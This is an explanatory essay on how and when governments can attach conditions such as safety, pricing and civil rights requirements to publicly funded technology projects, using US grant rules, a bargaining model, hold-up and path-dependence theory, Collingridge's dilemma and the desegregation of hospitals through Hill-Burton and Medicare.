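# When Conditions Can Be Attached to Large Public Technology Investments

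## How public money reaches a technology project, and where conditions enter

Governments support new technology through grants to laboratories, low-interest loans to factories, advance orders for vaccines, leases of public land and tax breaks. Business subsidies in upper-middle-income economies average 4.2% of GDP, the highest on record, according to World Bank figures cited by Vishnu Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at Harvard's Reimagining the Economy Project. By Julia Pamilih's count, three US laws passed in 2021 and 2022, including the one that funded semiconductor subsidies, were to add $2 trillion in federal spending over a decade. Congress has since repealed much of one of them.

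A government that funds a technology project can attach conditions, which are requirements the recipient must meet to get or keep public support. These may cover safety, security, access to the results or fair prices. In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik (2023) distinguish conditions from the activity a subsidy pays for. An export subsidy pays firms to export more, so the extra exports don't count as a condition. The subsidy has a condition if the government also requires the firms to do something they would normally regard as an extra cost, such as training workers or cutting pollution.

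A condition also needs a penalty for breaking it. During South Korea's rapid industrialization, firms that missed export targets lost preferential credit, and the state sometimes transferred their assets to competitors, as Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor (2025) recount in *Regulating via Conditionality*. They describe support with weak or no conditions as corporate welfare.

### One project, from law to closure

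Suppose a US nonprofit research institute wants a federal grant to build a pilot plant for a new battery material. The American rules make a good example because the government publishes them in detail. *The Grant Lifecycle*, on the government's portal for grant applicants, divides the process into pre-award, award and post-award phases, but a finer division makes it easier to see who can add a condition and at which stage.

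Congress creates a program through an authorizing statute and funds it through an appropriations act. It can put conditions in either, and these outrank any written later. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the authorizing statute first, then federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the individual grant agreement. According to *Post Federal Award Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, an agency must pass every such requirement on to the recipient, including those in general appropriations provisions, and incorporate it in the terms of the grant.

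Below Congress, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes grant rules for the whole executive branch, called the Uniform Guidance. The Guidance directly binds only the agencies, and the battery institute must follow it when the agency running the program applies it. In May 2026 OMB proposed that, once agencies had adopted a new regulation, OMB's later amendments would bind recipients without further rulemaking by each agency. Congress then passed a temporary spending law that bars OMB from finalizing the rule on or before December 11, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) explains. In mid-November, Congress had yet to decide whether to keep the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned rules* (2026). A spending law can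 therefore shape the general rules for grants as well as the conditions on a single program.

The agency then publishes a call for applications, known in the United States as a notice of funding opportunity. At this stage its staff decide who may apply, what the program is for and how reviewers will judge proposals. They could, for instance, require every applicant to submit a fire-safety plan. Before the award, according to the CDC's *Overview of Grant Process*, applicants also sign assurances that they comply with federal statutes.

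An agency can also obtain commitments when it selects recipients, because it can prefer applicants who offer more, but the rules limit this. On research grants, it may not favor applicants who volunteer to pay part of the cost unless a statute or agency regulation authorizes it and the call for applications says so. The agency can also attach extra terms to a recipient it considers high-risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards* lists several, including closer monitoring, additional prior approvals, and withholding permission to start the next phase until the recipient shows acceptable performance. The agency must first tell the recipient what the specific condition is and why it is being imposed.

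The award comes next. It is the signed agreement that commits public support to the recipient, and it is the most important document for the institute because it gathers the requirements from all the levels above and adds the agency's own. The agency should state the goals, the timeline and how it will measure progress, and it must spell out any right to terminate. If an award pays a fixed amount in parts, the two sides should agree in advance on each payment and the milestone (a defined step in the project) that triggers it, under the pre-award rules that CustomsMobile reproduces. OMB's proposed rule would prohibit fixed-amount awards altogether.

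Disbursement, the actual payment of money, may come much later. Agencies normally pay grant recipients in advance, but only the minimum they need for immediate costs. For construction, reimbursement is the preferred method under the rules, so the institute would probably spend its own or borrowed money first and then claim it back. The agency would have 30 days to pay.

Under the current rules, an agency is not free to make a new demand before each payment, even if it still holds most of the money. It may withhold payment for allowable costs only if a statute or regulation requires it, if the recipient has broken the terms of the award, or if the recipient is behind on a debt to the United States. When a recipient that broke the terms complies again, the agency must release the money. Unpaid funds therefore help an agency enforce the conditions already in the agreement far more than they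 help it add new ones.

During operation, the institute reports on its progress and the agency monitors it. If the institute breaks a term, the agency can impose specific conditions, the kind it uses for high-risk recipients. The agency must determine that these conditions cannot fix the problem before it can withhold payments, disallow costs, suspend or terminate the award, refuse further funding, or start proceedings to bar the institute from federal awards. The institute has a right to object.

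When an award ends, the agency either closes it or funds a further period. Closing it leaves the agency little to withhold. The institute has 120 days to file its final reports and must then keep its records for three years. Funding a further period requires a new agreement, in which the agency can include any conditions the statutes and regulations allow by then. The CDC says its post-award phase lasts one to five years, so agencies can add conditions to grants like these fairly often. They have no such opportunity with a plant that receives only one large payment.

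### Grants, loans, purchases, leases and tax relief

The institute's plant could receive help in other forms, and the place to put a condition changes with the form.

| Instrument | Where the conditions are | What the government can still withhold later |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Statute, regulations and award terms | Remaining payments if the recipient breaks the terms; future awards |
| Loan or loan guarantee | Loan or guarantee agreement | Undrawn funds; any debt relief |
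| Purchase contract | Call for bids and contract | Payment for goods not yet delivered; later orders |
| Land lease | Tender and lease | Use of the land; renewal |
| Tax relief | Tax statute | Relief for taxpayers that fail the legal test |

A loan connects the lender and borrower until the borrower repays it. KfW, Germany's state-owned development bank, made low-interest loans to people who built or refurbished homes to specified energy standards, and offered progressive debt relief. A lender that forgives part of a debt in steps can still withhold relief after paying out the whole loan.

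Under a purchase contract the government is a customer, and its bargaining power depends on the demand it can promise. During the Covid-19 pandemic the British government guaranteed demand for the vaccine that Oxford and AstraZeneca were developing, and the company agreed to supply it without profit while the pandemic lasted. Venugopalan credits the arrangement with 2.6 billion doses at accessible prices in 170 countries. Purchase contracts also tend to be easier for the government to leave. American procurement rules include "termination for convenience", which lets an agency end a contract even if the supplier is not at fault. OMB deliberately modeled its proposed power to end grants on that rule, as the law firm Wiley notes in *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* (2026).

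A public landlord usually has only one good opportunity to set a lease's terms, even though the lease lasts a long time. Scotland's ScotWind program, which leased areas of seabed for offshore wind farms, obtained large investment commitments from developers and capped the price they could bid. Venugopalan cites some estimates that comparable British and American programs raised up to 18 times more revenue.

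Tax relief, including relief for AI data centers, involves no negotiated award. A grant officer, lender, buyer or landlord can ask a particular recipient for more before signing, but any taxpayer that meets the legal test can claim tax relief. The legislature must therefore put the conditions in the statute, and adding one it left out requires another law.

The legislature can, however, write a schedule of rising requirements into the law. The clean-energy credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 used percentage thresholds that rose over time, so lawmakers set the later, stricter requirements in a single vote. In *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, Luuk Schmitz of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies considers such rules cruder than individual assessment but easier for firms to act on, because a firm can read what share of its inputs must qualify, or which labor standards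 apply, and plan accordingly.

### What governments ask for

Mazzucato and Rodrik first published their classification of conditions as a working paper. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Industrial and Corporate Change* in 2026, sorts conditions along the same four dimensions.

Conditions differ first in the type of behavior they seek from a firm. A government may want people to have access to the resulting product at a fair price, as with the Oxford vaccine. It may want to direct the firm's work towards a social goal such as net-zero emissions. It may want a share of the profits, or it may require the firm to reinvest them in research or training. Israel's research grants combined several of these aims, requiring profitable firms to repay the state through royalties and barring firms from moving the resulting know-how abroad. Safety and security requirements fit most naturally under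 direction, since they govern how a firm pursues its work rather than who gains from it.

Conditions also differ in how they share risks and rewards, that is, who pays if the project fails and who gains if it succeeds. Israel's royalties were lenient because a firm whose project failed owed nothing. Conditions also differ in whether they have a criterion that someone can check, and in who checks it. In Italy, clientelism and, in some cases, organized crime compromised the execution of Law 488/92, a program of regional investment subsidies.

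Mazzucato and Rodrik chose their cases to illustrate the variety of conditions, and say that they do not try to measure causal effects. Venugopalan concludes from these cases that conditions work when they are clear, monitorable and enforced, which is plausible, but the cases can't establish it. Mazzucato and Rodrik also distinguish between whether a condition made a firm do something it would not have done anyway and whether the public value was worth the cost, which is much harder to answer.

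### Fixed and negotiable conditions

The taxonomy's remaining dimension is whether conditions are fixed or negotiable. A fixed condition applies uniformly or follows a published schedule. KfW, for example, set the same building standards and interest rates for everyone, though it allowed some flexibility on repayment. A negotiable condition comes from consultation between the agency and the firm.

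Bulfone and colleagues, writing as political economists, draw a related distinction between "hard-coded" and "soft-coded" conditions. A hard-coded condition sets an observable requirement, such as a number of jobs, an export quota or a safety standard. A soft-coded condition changes how the firm is run or what it must disclose, without specifying the result. Examples include a public stake in the company, an independent director on its board, or a duty to share information with a regulator. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. An agency can negotiate a hard-coded job quota with each firm separately, and it can impose a soft-coded disclosure duty on every recipient. Canada did the latter when its pandemic loan program for large employers required continuing reports on greenhouse gas emissions.

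Soft-coded conditions are harder to enforce and, according to Bulfone and colleagues, often more contentious. But they can cover developments nobody can yet describe, which matters when a technology is too new for anyone to know what the right standard will be. Most policies mix the two types.

Schmitz approaches the same problem through timing. South Korea could set strict targets in advance because its firms were catching up with technology that others had already mastered. At the frontier, he argues, governments should rely less on detailed tests at the start and more on milestones, repayable advances and later evaluation. His main evidence is a European Union scheme that lets member states subsidize strategic projects, such as battery and hydrogen plants, that pass a detailed review. Approval has often taken four to five years, and 14 of the 27 member states have never taken part. Some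 firms have adapted to the rules by keeping projects just under the €50 million threshold that would trigger a clawback, a right to recover money already paid. One scheme with an unusual legal structure is weak evidence for a general rule, but it does show that reviewing projects individually has drawbacks, including delays for recipients.

Some governments take a middle approach by offering companies a choice of conditions. Under Morocco's Investment Charter of 2022, a company qualifies for incentives by investing about $5.5 million and creating 50 permanent jobs, or by creating 150 jobs if it invests less. Peter Reid calls such arrangements menus and notes that there is little evidence so far on how well they work.

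### Written, in effect, enforced

A condition has at least three dates: when someone writes it, when it begins to bind the recipient, and when someone acts on a breach. The terms "ex ante" and "ex post", often used in writing on industrial policy, can blur these dates. Mazzucato and Rodrik use "ex ante" for conditions on behavior that the government can check before it provides the benefit, and "ex post" for conditions on behavior that unfolds alongside the benefit or afterwards. Both terms describe when the firm must act, not when the government wrote the rule, and an agency may write both kinds of condition into the same call for applications.

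Suppose the call for the battery plant requires a working fire-suppression system before production starts. The agency sets this condition before choosing a recipient, and the institute accepts it by signing the award. But an inspector can't check the system until the building is up, perhaps three years later, and by then the agency may have reimbursed nearly all of the construction costs. It can still disallow costs or refuse the next grant, but it would have had much more to withhold if it had kept the same requirement and tied a large final payment to a successful test of the system.

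In practice, years can pass between these dates. OMB amended the Uniform Guidance in 2020, but the Department of Health and Human Services did not begin to update its grant regulations until October 2024, and it said the delay had confused recipients. The 2013 Guidance had let agencies end awards unilaterally only when a recipient broke the terms, and one of the 2020 amendments also let them end an award that no longer served the agency's priorities. The National Science Foundation put this broader power into its standard grant conditions by November 2020, without changing its regulations. Under the second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, agencies terminated billions of dollars' worth of grants, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration often relied on termination provisions already in the grant agreements.

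## Why conditions become harder to impose as a project advances

Once both sides have signed an award, the government has to bargain for any condition the agreement doesn't contain. Its bargaining power depends on how much it can credibly withhold or take back, compared with what the condition would cost the recipient. As a project advances, the government usually has less money left to withhold, the recipient has more to tear out and rebuild, and officials become less willing to stop the work. The government therefore has a limited period in which it can impose a new condition and expect the recipient to comply.

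### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these changes combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are hypothetical. A condition binds when

p × S ≥ C

Here S is the money the government can still withhold or recover, p is the chance that it would do so if the recipient refused, and C is the cost of complying. The expected loss from refusing is pS, so a recipient that cares only about money will comply if pS is at least C.

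Suppose a government promises a company $2 billion for a factory, paid in four equal yearly installments starting at signing. At signing, the company could meet a new safety requirement for $0.1 billion, because its engineers would only have to change drawings. That cost doubles each year as the company pours concrete and installs machinery. Meanwhile, the chance that the government would cut off the money falls from 0.9 at signing to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the following years. The table shows the situation just before each payment.

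| Year | Money not yet paid (S) | Chance of enforcement (p) | Expected loss from refusing (p × S) | Cost of complying (C) | Does the condition bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.0 billion | 0.9 | $1.8 billion | $0.1 billion | Yes |
| 1 | $1.5 billion | 0.7 | $1.05 billion | $0.2 billion | Yes |
| 2 | $1.0 billion | 0.5 | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| 3 | $0.5 billion | 0.3 | $0.15 billion | $0.8 billion | No |

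The condition binds until year 2. In year 3, complying would cost the company $0.8 billion and avoid an expected loss of $0.15 billion, so it refuses.

A full clawback would let the government recover everything it had paid, which keeps S, the amount at stake, at $2 billion throughout. The company then accepts the year-3 condition only if p, the chance of enforcement, is at least 0.4, because 0.4 × $2 billion is $0.8 billion. At the assumed 0.3, it still refuses. Without a clawback, the company would refuse even if enforcement were certain, because the government has only $0.5 billion left to withhold. Holding back more of the subsidy until the end would not be enough either, because with p at 0.3 the government would need about $2.7 billion at stake, more than the whole subsidy.

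If the cost of compliance had stayed at $0.1 billion, though, the condition would have been binding in year 3 even with no clawback and a reluctant government. In this example, the rising cost weakens the condition more than the shrinking balance does, because the cost is assumed to double. That assumption fits a change to a building's structure much better than a duty to publish test results, so different conditions on the same project can have windows of very different lengths.

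American grant rules generally bar an agency from withholding a payment to enforce a new demand, so p for such a demand may be close to zero from the day of the award.

### Who depends on whom after the money is spent

The best-known theory of how bargaining power shifts during an investment is the "obsolescing bargain," which Raymond Vernon set out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). It predicts that governments gain power as the investment proceeds. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reconstructs the argument as follows. A mining company can choose among several countries and has skills the host country lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has sunk its capital, it can't take the mine elsewhere. Local firms learn the business, and the mine may turn out more profitable than anyone expected. The government then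 raises taxes, adds conditions or expropriates the mine.

Vernon's theory seemed to fit the nationalizations of the early 1970s, but later tests on manufacturing gave it much weaker support. Eden and colleagues report that Kobrin's 1987 study, which used ownership shares to measure bargaining success, found little sign that manufacturers' bargains deteriorated, particularly in high technology. A manufacturer can keep a government interested by offering new products and further investment, while a mining company has less to offer after its mine opens.

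Mexico's dealings with foreign carmakers are a closer parallel to a government subsidizing a factory. Bennett and Sharpe found in 1979 that the Mexican government was strongest when the carmakers wanted to enter, because it controlled access to the market. The carmakers' bargaining power grew once they had built ties with local suppliers and distributors, and the promise of more technology kept the government dependent on them.

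Vernon's mine and the Mexican car plants both involved sunk investment, but they differed in which side could better withstand a breakdown. The mining company had put its own capital at risk, and the host country could take the mine. A government that subsidizes a factory also sinks money into it. If the factory closes, the government loses the jobs and output it paid for, and often a politically important project. Its bargaining position is likely to weaken over time unless it keeps something the company still needs.

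Some governments have also given up the power to reopen a bargain. According to *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*, investment treaties now protect foreign investors who don't want to renegotiate, so a government must get the first contract right, including terms for events that may happen later.

Economists call the general problem "hold-up". A buyer may choose among many suppliers before signing a contract, but once one of them has built something specially for that buyer, the buyer and supplier have few alternatives to each other. The economist Oliver Williamson called the resulting behavior "ex post small numbers opportunism". *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with the example of a printing press.

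A press owner installs a machine for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. The machine costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 a day to run, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is poor and push the price down almost to $3,500, because the owner could get no more by leaving. This would take up to $2,000 a day that the contract promised to the owner. With no second publisher, up to $3,000 a day would be at risk, because the contract pays the owner $4,000 a day above running costs and moving the press would earn only $1,000.

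The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that misses a day loses readers and advertisers, so the owner might invent a breakdown or high maintenance bills and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues point out that the threat works even when a court would eventually enforce the contract, because the publisher is harmed by the delay. They use this threat to explain why newspapers usually owned their presses, while book publishers, who could wait and could print anywhere in the country, usually didn't.

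A government that subsidizes a factory often wants it by a certain date and has no other factory partly built. If officials then demand a new safety measure, the company can say that the measure would delay production or make the project unprofitable, and officials may be unable to tell whether this is true.

Companies also fear hold-up, and this is a serious argument against late conditions. A company that expects the government to add expensive demands after it has invested may ask for a larger subsidy, build something it could easily sell to others, or stay out of the project. Klein and colleagues give investment in politically unstable countries as an obvious example. Rules that stop an agency from adding conditions before each payment therefore protect investment, even though they leave the government less time to set conditions. A government can reduce this conflict by stating in the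 award which demands it may make later, and by what procedure, so that the company can account for their cost before it commits.

Writing everything down also has drawbacks, because the two sides must foresee contingencies, detect breaches and pay for litigation. Klein and colleagues cite the lawsuits filed after Westinghouse, the American reactor manufacturer, canceled its commitments to supply uranium. Their main alternative is common ownership, which for a government would mean owning the factory. They concede that the manager could still resist, but it is cheaper to dismiss an employee than to sue a contractor.

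### Why compliance becomes more expensive

Part of the increase in C is physical. A company that must retrofit something it has already designed or built pays for the new work and for removing the old. The cost can keep growing after construction ends, because other people adapt to the building. Economists and political scientists call this process path dependence, in which early choices persist because they make later alternatives more costly.

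The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. The United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines soon avoided the jamming problem, and some had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY too.

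David's explanation is based on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught on QWERTY keyboards from the start. Offices wanted machines their typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next more likely. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but trained typists could not easily learn a new layout, so the machines changed to suit the typists.

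A late requirement has a better chance of success if it applies to a part of the system that is still cheap to change. For example, a data center operator can update software far more cheaply than it can replace AI chips that lack a required security feature.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) uses "path dependence" more narrowly than the claim that history matters. He limits it to processes in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely, because the path becomes harder to leave. He illustrates this with an urn holding one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. The first draw raises one color's share from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, the next draw can shift the share by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody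 can predict the final mix at the start, but a change that takes one added ball early on could take hundreds later.

The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four sources of this behavior in technologies, and Pierson extends them to politics. High set-up costs give people a reason to stay with one option. Users get better at what they already do. An option becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people choose the one they expect to win. A publicly funded factory can have all four, since its owner has paid for the tooling, its workers know the process, suppliers build to its specifications, and customers assume it will stay open.

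A subsidy is therefore more likely to change which technology prevails if it comes early. In the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), an economy can settle on a technology that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge. People who expect a technology to win have another reason to adopt it now, which can make it even harder to dislodge.

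Critics doubted that such traps do much harm, arguing that if a better alternative were worth the cost of switching, someone would profit by organizing the switch. According to a British Academy memoir of David, his replies were erudite but complex, and the historical cases that others have since documented, such as railway gauges, are stronger evidence than the theory. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that gauges persist even when engineers prefer another width, because a railway that converts its track alone pays for the conversion and can no longer exchange trains with its neighbors.

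Most of this dispute concerns whether the world ended up with an inferior technology, but a late condition can be hard to impose even when the technology is not inferior. Even if QWERTY is as good as any rival, a rule requiring another keyboard would have cost much less to follow in 1880 than in 1910.

Pierson argues that political arrangements are even harder to reverse than market ones. Politicians often have short time horizons, competition does less to remove bad arrangements, and institutions usually make changing a law harder than keeping it. Those who gain from an arrangement may also use their political power to protect it. This applies to missing conditions as well as to physical plant. If a program starts without a safety requirement, its recipients get used to working without one and have a reason to lobby against adding one.

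### Why governments become reluctant to enforce

A government may not withhold money from a project even when it still has plenty left to withhold. One reason is escalating commitment, the tendency of decision-makers to invest more in a failing course of action because they have already invested so much. Stopping a project means accepting a certain loss and giving up any hope of success. Decision-makers may also want to avoid admitting a mistake in public.

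*Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) looks for this behavior in two Dutch railways. The Betuweroute is a freight line of about 160 kilometers from the port of Rotterdam towards Germany, and HSL-South is the Dutch part of a high-speed network linking Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam. Parliament formally decided to build both in 1996, but the paper dates the real decision to 1992, when the government opened a special planning procedure for each.

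The size of each cost overrun depends heavily on the baseline year. The Betuweroute cost €4.66 billion, 12.7% above the 1996 estimate but 64.6% above the 1992 one. HSL-South cost €7.17 billion, 110% above the 1996 estimate and 404% above the 1992 one. The government had in effect committed itself when it thought both lines would cost far less, and it was unwilling to reconsider as the estimates rose.

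On the freight line, the government had chosen its solution before it studied alternatives such as expanding inland shipping. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis found more capacity on the existing corridor than expected, which would have allowed construction in phases. Decision-makers ignored the finding, and they went ahead even though the project missed its environmental objectives. The committee that later investigated both lines concluded that the cabinet had intended the planning procedure to make its decision harder to reverse. Some lock-in is therefore deliberate, and a minister who wants a project built has reason to reduce p.

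Several political parties understood private financing to be a precondition for building the Betuweroute. By the time private financing proved impossible, abandoning the project was no longer a realistic option, and some of the parties felt deceived. They had stated the requirement early enough, but nothing stopped the project from advancing while it remained unmet. Nuclear reactor safety can raise the same difficulty. In a 1961 case, the US Supreme Court allowed construction of a plant to begin before regulators had settled whether it could operate safely.

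This evidence is limited because Cantarelli and colleagues chose two large, well-documented projects and searched them for signs of lock-in, without comparing them with projects that governments canceled. Dating an informal decision also takes judgment. They call 1992 the "point of no return" but acknowledge that withdrawal was still possible before construction began, which suggests that the obstacle was political. Still, the two cases make it plausible that a legislature that waits for the formal vote to attach conditions may be acting years after the government has decided.

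Smaller changes remained possible much later. Planners added a stop at Antwerp to the high-speed line after public pressure, and builders bored the freight line's tunnels, a method nobody had foreseen at the start. Officials may be unwilling to cancel a railway but still willing to alter part of it. The same probably applies to penalties. A government might be likely to withhold $50 million but very unlikely to demand the return of $2 billion from a company that employs thousands of people. A full clawback raises S in the model but may lower p, so a smaller penalty could be the stronger threat.

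### What the model leaves out

The model counts only the money in one award, but recipients often want more than one. Klein and colleagues consider the loss of future business a major reason companies keep promises that no court would enforce. Suppose the company in the example also expects future awards, and the government would deny them with the same probability of 0.3 if it did not comply. The year-3 condition would then bind if those awards were worth about $2.2 billion to the company. Future awards may give a government substantial bargaining power over a company that depends on public contracts, but almost none over a company building its only factory.

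Reputation affects the government as well. If the government lets one company ignore a condition, others will expect the same treatment, so enforcing a condition can matter more than the money at stake in a single case. But a government known for surprising recipients with new conditions will have trouble finding others.

Political pressure can change p in either direction. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances at home and abroad, and it obtained nearly full compensation. Anaconda, an American company that lacked domestic allies, got nothing, according to the study by Theodore Moran that Eden and colleagues describe. A recipient is also harder to punish when unions, suppliers and local politicians support it. But an accident can turn the public against a recipient and quickly make enforcement popular.

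The government could also pay $0.65 billion of the compliance cost in year 3, leaving the company to pay $0.15 billion, the same as its expected loss from refusing. But the government could have secured the safety measure for much less at the start. Alternatively, if it has the votes, it could pass a law that applies to every factory, funded or not.

The model's most important omission is the knowledge officials need to write the requirement. It assumes they could have written it at any time, so the first day looks like the best day to do so.

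### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people know too little about a new technology's harms in its early stages to justify controlling it. But he added that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

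Suppose, in the factory example, that officials at signing can think of four safety requirements, only one of which addresses the danger that will arise. Imposing any one of them would cost $0.1 billion, but imposing all four might drive the company away. By year 3, officials know which one they need but can no longer make the company adopt it. A badly chosen early condition can even do harm if it locks in a design that turns out to be dangerous.

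C in the model is close to what Collingridge called "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He expected this cost to be highest for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure. Many projects that governments subsidize have these features, partly because private investors find such projects too risky to fund alone.

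The dilemma is real, but history doesn't support its most pessimistic version. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Often the technology was new but could cause harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory still burns fuel and discharges known chemicals, and regulators can predict the effects. Control often came late, but it did come. Governments made cars cleaner, for example, after millions were already on the road.

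Aviation succeeded in a different way. Nobody can calculate every route to a crash, but designers build in redundancy, and a limited number of competent operators share what they learn from small failures. The article argues that control is harder when the mechanism of harm is new, when the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad capability without clear boundaries. It also warns that catching up later works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. The argument is largely conceptual and supported by well-known cases.

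The best time to write a condition on public funding therefore depends on the hazard. Officials funding the battery plant know that batteries can catch fire, so they have no reason to wait before requiring fire suppression. They may not yet know how a new material will behave after ten years of use. For that hazard, they could require the institute to test samples, report the results and leave room for equipment that might be needed later. These are what Bulfone and colleagues call soft-coded conditions, and the institute gives up little by accepting them at the start.

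Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies and decisions that people can correct. He favored keeping several options open, building in small units, and keeping fixed costs low when nobody could estimate the cost of a mistake. C then rises slowly, and the government can wait to learn more without losing its chance to impose conditions. He also saw that institutions resist this advice because competition between firms or countries narrows the choice of technologies, and experts attached to one technology tend to be optimistic about it.

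He took an example from energy planning. Planners worried much more about a shortage than about building the wrong system, so they assumed high growth in demand and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra supply, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Smaller and more varied projects would have been easier to correct, but they would have lost some of the economies of scale that made the large stations attractive.

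## Conditions set before the first payment

When the federal government began a national program of hospital construction in 1946, officials knew the harm that racial segregation did in American hospitals and could have written an effective rule against it. They therefore did not face Collingridge's dilemma, but they still wrote a weak rule. Twenty years later the government refused to make payments under Medicare, its new health insurance program for the elderly, to any hospital that had not desegregated, and most hospitals complied within months.

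A government's bargaining power is usually greatest before the first payment, but this is also when the recipient loses least by refusing, so an early condition may drive off the organizations the government wants to change. In 1966, 214 Southern hospitals gave up all federal funding rather than integrate, but the government kept the requirement. In the early 1990s, about ten companies told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, that they would not sign agreements containing a "reasonable pricing" clause, and NIH dropped the clause in 1995.

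### Hill-Burton: the money went first

The 1946 Hill-Burton Act required the hospitals it funded to provide care without regard to race, but it allowed separate facilities for Black and white patients if the services were of similar quality. The government did not actively enforce even the requirement of similar quality, according to *Can federal policy help overcome systemically reinforced racial inequities*, and Southern states spent more per person on care for white residents. The act also required hospitals to treat some patients who could not pay, but this requirement went largely unenforced for decades.

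In 1955 local branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, assessed 67 general hospitals in cities in seven Southern states. Only four admitted Black patients without restrictions, according to *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020).

Patients and doctors eventually turned to the courts. In Greensboro, North Carolina, three hospitals had received Hill-Burton money under a state plan that specified segregated facilities. In 1962, several physicians and patients sued two of them, along with George Simkins, a dentist who led the local chapter of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The trial court dismissed the case because it considered private hospitals exempt from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In November 1963, a federal appeals court reversed that decision by three votes to two. It held that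 the guarantee applied to the hospitals because they took part in the Hill-Burton program, and it struck down the act's separate-but-equal provision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the hospitals' appeal in March 1964 (Sanford, 2023, *Conditions of Participation*).

From then on, a hospital that discriminated could not lawfully receive new construction money, and plaintiffs could sue hospitals that had received construction money in the past. But they had to sue one hospital at a time, and the government could not withhold a grant that a hospital had already spent. Lawsuits were also slow. James Walker Memorial Hospital in Wilmington, North Carolina, spent a decade in litigation over its segregated facilities. In 1965 it still kept a separate building for Black patients behind the main one, and staff wheeled them across for surgery.

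### A condition without much money behind it

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination in any institution that received federal funds. Congress passed it before creating the largest programs it would cover. Joseph Califano, an assistant to President Lyndon Johnson, later said that nobody had foreseen how much federal money would begin to flow in 1965, and that if the civil rights bill had come after the spending laws, "it would have never passed". This is one insider's recollection, but his reasoning is plausible, because opponents of Title VI in 1964 could not yet see how much federal money a hospital or school district would lose by refusing to comply.

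At first the Johnson administration relied on hospitals to comply voluntarily. Between July and October 1965 the US Civil Rights Commission surveyed 39 hospitals in Southern and border states. Two, both in Maryland, had largely desegregated before the act. Eleven had made significant changes since, and 26 still discriminated. Macon Hospital in Georgia had turned its building for Black patients into one for welfare patients. Between 60 and 70 percent of the hospital's welfare patients were Black, and the Commission's staff found no room or ward in the building that Black and white patients shared.

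The Commission concluded that the pace of change depended mainly on each hospital's administrator or board, and much less on the Public Health Service, which was responsible for enforcing Title VI in hospitals. In December 1965 civil rights lawyers sent the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Report on the Implementation of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act* (1965), with recommendations for the coming year, to John Gardner, the secretary of health, education and welfare. Black medical leaders and the NAACP also publicly criticized his department.

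### Certification before Medicare paid

Medicare was due to start on July 1, 1966. Early that year the department decided that no hospital could take part until officials had certified that it complied with Title VI. It created an Office of Equal Health Opportunity within the Public Health Service to run the certification.

The Public Health Service wrote to hospitals asking for a signed assurance and a completed questionnaire by March 15. Even a hospital that met all of Medicare's other requirements could not take part without filing both and complying with Title VI. Officials then compared the questionnaire answers with what they found on site. Federal guidelines required a hospital to assign patients to rooms, wards and buildings, and to match medical staff with patients, "without regard to race, color, or national origin". The hospital also had to tell its employees, and the people it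 had previously excluded, that it now complied.

The government had very few people to do this work. Peter Libassi told WHYY's *Medicare and the desegregation of health care*, a public radio report, that he led a civil rights unit of six people inside the department. Gardner's team asked for volunteers from across the department, and hundreds came forward. Agency lawyers and civil rights activists trained the volunteers, who began visiting hospitals in teams in April. Local activists and Black hospital workers told them what to look for.

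Hospitals had a lot of money at stake. Libassi recalled that they were hoping to get about 25 percent of their income from the department that year. The newspaper AFRO reported that Surgeon General William Stewart, who headed the Public Health Service, expected most hospitals to receive more than 30 percent of their income from Medicare.

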